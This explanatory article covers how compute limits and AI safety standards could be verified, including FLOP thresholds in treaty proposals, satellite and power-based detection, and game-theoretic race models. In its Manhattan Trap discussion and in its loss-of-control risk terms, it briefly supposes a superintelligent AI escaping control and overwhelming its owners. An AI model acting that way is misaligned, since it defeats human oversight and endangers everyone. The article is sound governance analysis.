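# Verifying limits on AI training compute and shared AI safety standards

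## What are these limits and standards, and what does verifying them mean?

A limit on AI training compute is a rule about how much computation a developer may use to create an AI model. A shared AI safety standard is a common rule about how developers test, secure, train or release their models, regardless of how much computation they use. Governments or companies could agree to either. Most of the activity these rules cover takes place in guarded buildings, on equipment outsiders never see, so a party that follows a rule can't easily tell whether the others do too. Verification is the process of gaining justified confidence that the other parties are following the rule.

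In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. On 3 December, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

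### Compute and how to count it

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, which means adjusting them repeatedly so that the network scores better on some task (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). Anyone who has a trained model's weights can run the model, and running it is called inference.

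Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a computer performs them. Readers often confuse the total with the rate, partly because some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), write the rate as FLOPS.

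Developers train large models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic that training requires. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates it at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and counts all other chips in "H100-equivalents". Large developers put thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts continuously, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

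From these figures anyone can work out how long a training run takes:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Forty per cent is a reasonable round figure. Ten thousand H100s then deliver 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds on them, or about 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on the same chips, or 29 days on ten times as many. An inspector who knows how many chips are in a building and how many days they have been running can use the same formula to calculate the most compute anyone could have used for training there.

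Estimates of training time depend heavily on the assumed utilisation, the share of their rated speed at which the chips run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, estimate that 16 H100s need "around one week" for 10²² FLOP. The same group's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures assume that the chips run at full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, the times become about 18 days and five years.

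Counting FLOP also needs rules, because developers who want to stay under a limit have some choice in what to count. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Their definition of a training run covers pre-training, in which the model first learns from a very large dataset, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. If a small model is trained on a large model's output, Aguirre also includes the compute used to make the large model in the small model's total. Without a rule like this, a company could report only the compute used to train the small one.

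Verification is also difficult because most chips that can run a model can also train one. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods gives the example of a state that insists it uses its chips only for inference, a claim the other side needs some way to check. Counting the chips shows what the state could have done with them, but not whether it used them for training.

### Why anyone would limit compute

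Limits on training compute are meant to address concerns about what a model can do, and MIRI concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better than one on compute. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late, whereas they can estimate the compute before they start. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers the testers thought to look for.

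Compute is also the easiest ingredient to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts it with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects that take up space and use power in ways outsiders can detect, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Training compute is a rough measure of danger. Better data or a better algorithm can make a small run produce a stronger model than a large one, and MIRI acknowledges that the effect of compute spent after pre-training is poorly understood. The case for compute limits therefore rests mainly on the fact that compute can be counted in advance. Accurate counting does little to answer the objection that compute is too loosely linked to danger.

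### Kinds of commitment

The simplest commitment is a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. To verify that a party is complying, the other parties need evidence that it has not carried out a larger training run, and that evidence has to cover every chip the party controls.

A licence allows a training run only if an authority approves it first. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site and have access to the training code and data. A duty to declare is lighter because the developer only has to report the run. Aguirre proposes that American developers register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and mentions that a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had a weaker version of this rule at 10²⁶. In a scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board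 describes, developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the firms that rent out computing power check for the notification before they grant access. A duty to declare becomes a licence if those firms may serve only registered developers.

A cap on capacity limits FLOP/s or the number of chips, instead of the total FLOP in one run. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. This is meant to make cheating slow, since reaching the banned 10²⁴ FLOP with 16 chips would take five years, as calculated above. Aguirre would cap how fast a developer may run a single model, out of concern that a very fast AI is dangerous even if its training stayed within the limits.

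Unlike compute limits, shared safety standards have no single number that decides whether a party has complied. Aguirre sorts systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A system strong in two of the three would need independent audits and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of the system is safe. A system strong in all three would need official approval of its safety and security plan before training begins. Inspectors checking such standards have to judge the quality of tests and arguments, and competent inspectors may disagree.

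Real rules mix these types. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but it does not ban large training runs.

### Where the proposals set their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found specific thresholds in only four: the three already introduced and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. In the table, "regulated" means the activity needs a declaration, monitoring or a licence.

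| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Computing speed capped at | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

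Two entries are uncertain. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, though, so the stricter reading may still be intended. Koopmanschap and Barten describe Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP as a licensing threshold, but Aguirre's own example is only a registration requirement.

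Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. They counted between 50 and 100 models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. The weights of many of these models are public and can't be recalled, but a treaty could still stop people from improving them much.

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 1,000 H100s to finish a run at the lower threshold in 29 days, and about a million to finish one at the higher threshold in the same time. Finding a thousand chips is a very different job for inspectors from finding a million, so a claim that compute limits are verifiable means little without a stated threshold. Thresholds in earlier proposals vary even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists some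 from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

The proposed limits vary widely because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI says so outright and therefore argues for caution. It proposes a ban that starts slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the ban would restrict the great many organisations that can afford one. MIRI also accepts that a limit set too low would prevent a lot of useful AI. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so any of these limits would need revision.

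### What counts as verification

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Its government reports the run by sending the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors monitor the run while it is under way and may ask for saved copies of the half-trained model. Someone may later audit the run by comparing the logs with the declaration. The other parties verify the run by using all this information, along with their own satellite images and intelligence, to judge whether it matched what the company declared. If it did not, they enforce the treaty through measures ranging from diplomatic protest to sanctions and beyond.

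Authors define verification differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the whole system to taxation, in which the tax code sets the rules, employers enforce them by withholding tax from wages, and the tax office verifies compliance afterwards through audits. The analogy is helpful, but it suggests that verification happens only after the fact. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. This includes both satellite photographs of building sites and live readings from power meters. The broader definition suits AI better because an audit that uncovers a forbidden model a year later may come too late to help.

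Reporting alone isn't verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the US and China have all had rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but says these reports cannot replace outside checks. A company that breaks a limit will presumably also be willing to leave the training run out of its report.

Harack and colleagues call the party that shows its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both. Some checks need no help from the Prover, and arms-control treaties call these national technical means. Satellite images are the standard example. Such checks can reveal a new data centre or power station, but they reveal little about which computations a data centre's chips perform. To verify the computations, the Verifier needs the Prover to cooperate by admitting inspectors or installing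 measuring devices.

Cooperation extends only to declared capacity, the chips that a party has reported and opened to monitoring. The party may also have hidden capacity. Even if a Verifier proved that every declared chip obeyed the limit, the country could still have broken it by training on hidden chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project.

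### Missed violations and false alarms

Any check can miss a real violation or flag a party that has done nothing wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten give examples of both. Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are little evidence of exactly where the cut-off lies, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate rests on a single analysis. Small data centres are plausibly harder to detect, since they have the same air conditioning as supermarkets.

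Electricity records tend to lead to the opposite error, making other sites look like data centres. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 innocent sites with large steady loads and one secret training site. A check that catches the secret site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 20 false alarms, so only about 1 in 23 alarms will be real. The Verifier can make the check more sensitive to miss fewer violations, but this will produce more false alarms. Each false alarm leads to an inspection or a diplomatic quarrel with a party that was keeping its word, while a single missed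 violation may be all a cheater needs. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter and use other kinds of evidence to confirm the findings.

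## Is an AI agreement a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game?

A missed violation matters most when the parties want to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the limit whenever it could do so undetected, so monitoring has to catch nearly every attempt. In a coordination game, each side would keep the limit as long as the other does, so monitoring mainly has to reassure each side that the other is complying.

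In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a coordination game, also known as a stag hunt, assurance game or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, whereas the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

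In both games, a side whose rival races should race too. If the rival holds back, the side should still race in a prisoner's dilemma but should hold back in a coordination game. Much of the argument about AI agreements is over how tempting it would be to race against a rival that holds back.

Most of the models describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all human mental work, or to superintelligence, which would do it far better than people. They don't describe a particular treaty, so "holding back" can stand for staying under a compute limit or following a shared safety standard.

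### RAND's one-shot model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts speed ahead of reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other will receive a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control of the AI and conflict between great powers.

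Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore changes its payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Here 0.5 − x is how much haste raises the chance of winning, and A − B is the value that winning adds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is less than c.

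If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the temptation to accelerate is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. When c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first in each cell.

| c = 1 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 7, 7 | 4.8, 7.2 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

Country 1 gets 7.2 instead of 7 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 6 instead of 4.8 by accelerating against a hasty one. Country 2 has the same payoffs. So both accelerate and get 6, although each would get 7 if both were cautious. Now let c = 2.

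| c = 2 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 7, 7 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 6.2, 3.8 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating against a cautious rival now yields 6.2, less than the 7 from holding back, so neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But against an accelerating rival, accelerating still yields more than holding back (5 versus 3.8), so each will accelerate if it expects the other to. In this model, fear of a catastrophe restrains a country only while it thinks the other might hold back too. No value of c would make a country hold back against an accelerating rival, because the comparison is between 7 − c and 5.8 − c, and c cancels out.

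Raising B, the loser's expected payoff, can also change the game. If B were 6 instead of 4, the temptation would fall to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the game would be a coordination game even with c = 1. A promise to share the benefits of AGI could therefore partly replace fear as a reason to cooperate, provided the other side believed it.

The result depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. It seems plausible, though, that two reckless projects are more dangerous than one. Suppose that one country accelerating lowers everyone's payoff by 1, but both accelerating lowers it by 2.5. Each country then gets 4.5 if both accelerate, which is worse than the 4.8 it gets from holding back alone. Each would still like to be the only one accelerating, but would hold back if it were sure the other would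 accelerate. This is a game of chicken, in which each side tries to be the first to commit to racing. Abraham and colleagues call chicken unrealistic for AGI, but their reasons apply only when c is fixed.

### The Leuven model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would gain by pausing the development of superintelligence. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Two, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Their model has four variables:

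- Δ, the capability gap between the leading state and the lagging one, which is 0 at parity.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all).
- C, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty, which is high when a lead in capability says little about who will win.

Each state either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races, with s = 0.85. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by C. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys support only a rough estimate near 15%.

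If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a pausing rival improves a state's odds by a factor of e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. Comparing expected payoffs then gives two thresholds. A state pauses against a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

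C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × L − 1

At parity, L = 0.5. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, b is 0.75. The threshold for pausing when the rival pauses is (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76. The threshold for pausing when the rival races is (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.16.

These two numbers separate three outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Preemption, where C is below 0.76, both states race. At parity, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer that neither raced. Trust, where C is between 0.76 and 2.16, is a coordination game in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 2.16, each state pauses whatever the other does.

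Safe Harmony can't happen in RAND's model because once one country accelerates, everyone faces the full harm, so the other country's restraint makes nobody safer. In the Leuven model, the risk depends on who wins. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it still has a 32% chance of winning, and would win safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%. A state that fears catastrophe enough would accept a lower chance of winning in return for that reduction.

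### When one side is ahead

The fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when there is a capability gap between the states. A gap of 0.2, with the other values unchanged, moves the thresholds apart and gives the leader a 73% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
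| Either state at parity | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

When C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. The leader is likely to win anyway, so extra speed helps it little and mostly adds risk. The laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners, and with W = 1 it gets nothing from losing.

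At this gap, no value of C gives a coordination game. Both states race when C is below 0.70, and both pause when it is above 1.57, because the leader is certain to pause and the laggard prefers to join it. The range of C that gives a coordination game shrinks as the gap grows and vanishes at a gap of about 0.12, when the leader's chance of winning reaches 64%. If either the United States or China is clearly ahead, a treaty between them may be difficult less because two willing parties distrust each other than because the party behind has a reason to cheat. Roussel and colleagues give no way to measure the gap in chips or months, so we can't use the model to determine which case applies.

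A "pause" in the formulas is also a careful race, much like RAND's baseline, rather than a moratorium. When both states pause, one still wins and collects the full value of a safe superintelligence. A real ban would deny both states that prize for as long as it lasted, which would make mutual restraint less attractive than the thresholds suggest. Somebody always builds superintelligence in the formulas, so σ can't really represent doubt about whether it is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues describe σ.

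### The risk that governments believe in

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce a government's payoff by 20 in the units of the RAND example. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has c = 1 and faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 10% has c = 2 and faces a coordination game. Experts' estimates of this chance differ by much more than these two do.

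Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same costs and benefits. If they don't, one country that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. Suppose country 1 believes that c is 2 and country 2 believes that it is 1. Country 2 will accelerate whatever country 1 does. Country 1 would have kept an agreement, but it knows that country 2 will accelerate, so it accelerates too. The same thing happens if both believe that c is 2 but each thinks the other believes it is 1. Each government therefore has to be persuaded of the danger and know that the other is persuaded too. This is presumably why Abraham and colleagues want the two countries to share information about risks as well as verify each other's commitments.

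The Leuven thresholds are even more sensitive to beliefs about risk than they appear. In the formulas, 1 − s sets both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains by racing, so lowering the risk to 1% also removes nearly all of the speed advantage, and the thresholds at parity become 1.44 and 1.54. But a government that doubts the danger doesn't usually doubt that safety work is slow. If racing keeps its full speed advantage and the perceived risk is 1%, a state pauses with a pausing rival only when C is above about 25, and pauses alone only when C is above about 54. A state that thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning is good would then race, although it would pause alone if it put the risk at 15%.

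Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year thought AI threatened humanity's future. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues also cite the American executive order of 2023, which has since been rescinded. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence about C, because a government can sign a declaration without agreeing to slow down.

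### How tempting is it to race alone?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because breaking out of it is easy and falling months behind could be permanent. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments and responds with a short model.

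In that model, a state that wins the race with a controllable AI gains W and its rival loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both lose D. If neither builds, both get zero. Racing against a rival that holds back is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. That is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, whenever

q > W ÷ (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, q has to be above 50%, which is Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include the damage from losing to a rival, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building. Fear of Chinese or American dominance therefore gives a state a reason to race only if it expects the other to race.

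The formula is simple, so the disagreement is about the size of D ÷ W, and even people who accept the danger may value winning enormously. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post also assumes that nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. Someone who expects other disasters that superintelligence might have prevented would put the value of mutual restraint below zero.

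Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at the same kind of game with a different argument. They assume, as supporters of a race tend to, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. Rivals would then have reason to attack a superintelligence project before it finishes. An AI that could overwhelm a great power's army could presumably also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's government. They illustrate the result with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

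The drop from 10 to 2 depends heavily on the assumption that states want only to survive. Such a state gains little by winning, since it also survives if nobody builds superintelligence. For a state that wants to dominate, winning might be worth far more than 10. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's 2024 wish for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI, which sounds like more than survival. They treat the American race camp as defensive, but a Chinese official who read Amodei's words might disagree.

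They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, with results it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building it to below 10% would reverse the choice, so the decision depends heavily on whether diplomacy can influence what China does.

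*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues partly that the prize is smaller than it looks, because a leader may need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal model weights, copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, or sabotage data centres. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. Adding the dangers of a race lowers mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes mutual racing worse for both sides but doesn't change either side's choice, because racing is still better whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0).

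Doubts about the prize then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on their numbers it is still weakly dominant, because a state does equally well by racing or holding back against a rival that holds back, and better by racing against one that races. A cautious government that wasn't sure of its rival would still race. The game becomes a coordination game only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. They mention that human extinction may be much worse than defeat by a rival, which could lower the payoff that far, but they leave this out of the table. They also warn readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers, so the tie between racing and holding back may only be a result of rounding.

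### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets the opposite result, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. The model describes two states that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and its value V goes to the leader, apart from a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. The payoffs are

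Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V = 10, π = 0.8, I = 1, S = 0 and D = 100. The leader expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the follower expects −20. Each state would rather lead, even though both are worse off than if no one deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −193 and −200, and the advantage of leading is still 7.

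Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". A state prefers leading to following once V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), which is 1.25 here. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π), which is 26.25 when D is 100 and about 251 when D is 1,000. The region lies between these two thresholds, so it widens as D grows.

A state has more reason to race if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, its expected loss from following is 25 instead of 20, so the advantage of leading rises from 7 to 12. The extra 5 is D multiplied by the difference in safety, so the states most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Several AI companies use similar reasoning when they justify being at the frontier by saying that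 somebody less careful would otherwise be there.

Tan's algebra is right, but Tan calculates the follower's payoff on the assumption that the rival deploys at once and at the same level of risk. The model has no option for both to wait while π rises with further safety research. Tan acknowledges that RAND models the choice made before a race begins, whereas Tan's own model takes the rival's acceleration as the default. The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest, because the shared loss also cancels out in RAND's tables once the rival has chosen to accelerate. They differ on whether a state can still expect its rival to hold back.

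Whether an AI agreement is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game is partly a question of fact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing modest government spending, the movement of researchers between countries and the many leading models whose weights were public. They also worried that racing could be self-fulfilling, since a state that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people who are visibly racing may still be mistaken about whether going fast is good for them. If so, better information could change their behaviour even if the prize stayed the same.

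Tan's model also suggests remedies that work after a race has started. One is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. This penalty doesn't cancel out, but it would have to be huge, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Another remedy is sharing the AGI's value. In the example above, with D at 100, a state would rather follow than lead if the follower's share were above about 44%. Few governments are likely to promise a rival that much, and the rival may not believe such a promise.

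Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike add to the pressure against cooperation, as does repeated play, which can support cooperation in other models. But conditions for cooperation may appear when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. Pessimists and optimists therefore seem to agree that shared danger favors restraint when a state can still choose it. They disagree about how large the danger is and whether states still have that choice.

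### Companies as players

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply the same reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safety, security and the social effects of its products at an acceptable level, and defects if it cuts that spending to move faster. Cooperating companies can still compete on everything else.

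Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate if

p × (payoff from mutual cooperation) + (1 − p) × (payoff from cooperating alone)

is greater than

p × (payoff from defecting alone) + (1 − p) × (payoff from mutual defection)

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (a high p), a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss from being let down, a small gain from letting the other down, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because each company does better by defecting whether or not its rival cooperates. Trust-building measures, such as joint research or more openness, can therefore secure cooperation only if the payoffs already form a coordination game or something else changes them into one.

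Much of the harm from a company's unsafe AI system falls on people who are neither its makers nor its customers. In the RAND example, suppose haste does 2 units of harm to society for each company involved, but each company bears only half of that. Each company's c is then 1, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, even though they would face a coordination game if they bore all the harm. A nation that loses a war or a city bears more of the harm from its own recklessness than a company that can go bankrupt.

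Unlike states, companies have a government above them that can change the payoffs. If a liability law makes each company pay the whole 2, none is tempted to defect alone. Askell and colleagues think this is roughly why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe products expensive for them. Self-regulation has a mixed record. American nuclear companies set up a body that inspects members' plants, and observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful penalties.

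Companies may also feel less pressure to race than the models imply. Latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being second is sometimes better. Managers and employees also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case, but they warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies start to believe it of one another.

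Any such agreement must also comply with competition law, which forbids companies to fix prices or otherwise collude at their customers' expense. An agreement among rivals on a minimum level of safety testing is quite different from one to divide up a market, but the law may not make the two easy to tell apart in advance.

### Whose standard?

The cases so far assume that both sides agree on what cooperation would be. They may instead both want a common standard but disagree about which one to adopt. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Either shop is a stable choice, since neither friend would leave the other to go elsewhere alone.

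Suppose two countries, or two companies, each have their own standard for testing AI models. If both use the same standard, they can recognise each other's results, and the side that already uses it doesn't have to switch. The payoffs might look like this, using invented numbers.

| | Side 2 uses side 1's standard | Side 2 uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 uses its own standard | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
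| Side 1 uses side 2's standard | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both sides use the same standard, neither wants to leave it, even the side that would have preferred the other. But if they choose at the same time without an agreement, they may not reach a shared standard. In one equilibrium, each side insists on its own standard two times in three, and they end up with different standards five times in nine. Each side's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about 1.67, less than the 2 it would have had by accepting the rival's standard at the start.

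Political scientists who study international institutions have long distinguished choosing between standards from the prisoner's dilemma, including Arthur Stein in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) and Duncan Snidal in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). A prisoner's dilemma calls for surveillance and penalties to deter cheating, whereas the main task in choosing a standard is bargaining over which one to adopt. The resulting agreement needs little enforcement because leaving it hurts the side that leaves. The bargaining can still be bitter, since the side that gives way may have to use the other's preferred standard for a long time.

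Countries would have much to bargain over in setting compute limits. Proposed bans start at very different levels of training compute, and a country whose developers get strong results from modest runs would presumably accept a low ceiling more readily than one that has invested in huge data centres. The rules for counting FLOP raise similar conflicts. A country may also claim that its preferred limit is the safe one, which makes it hard to tell a real disagreement about risk from an attempt to gain an advantage.

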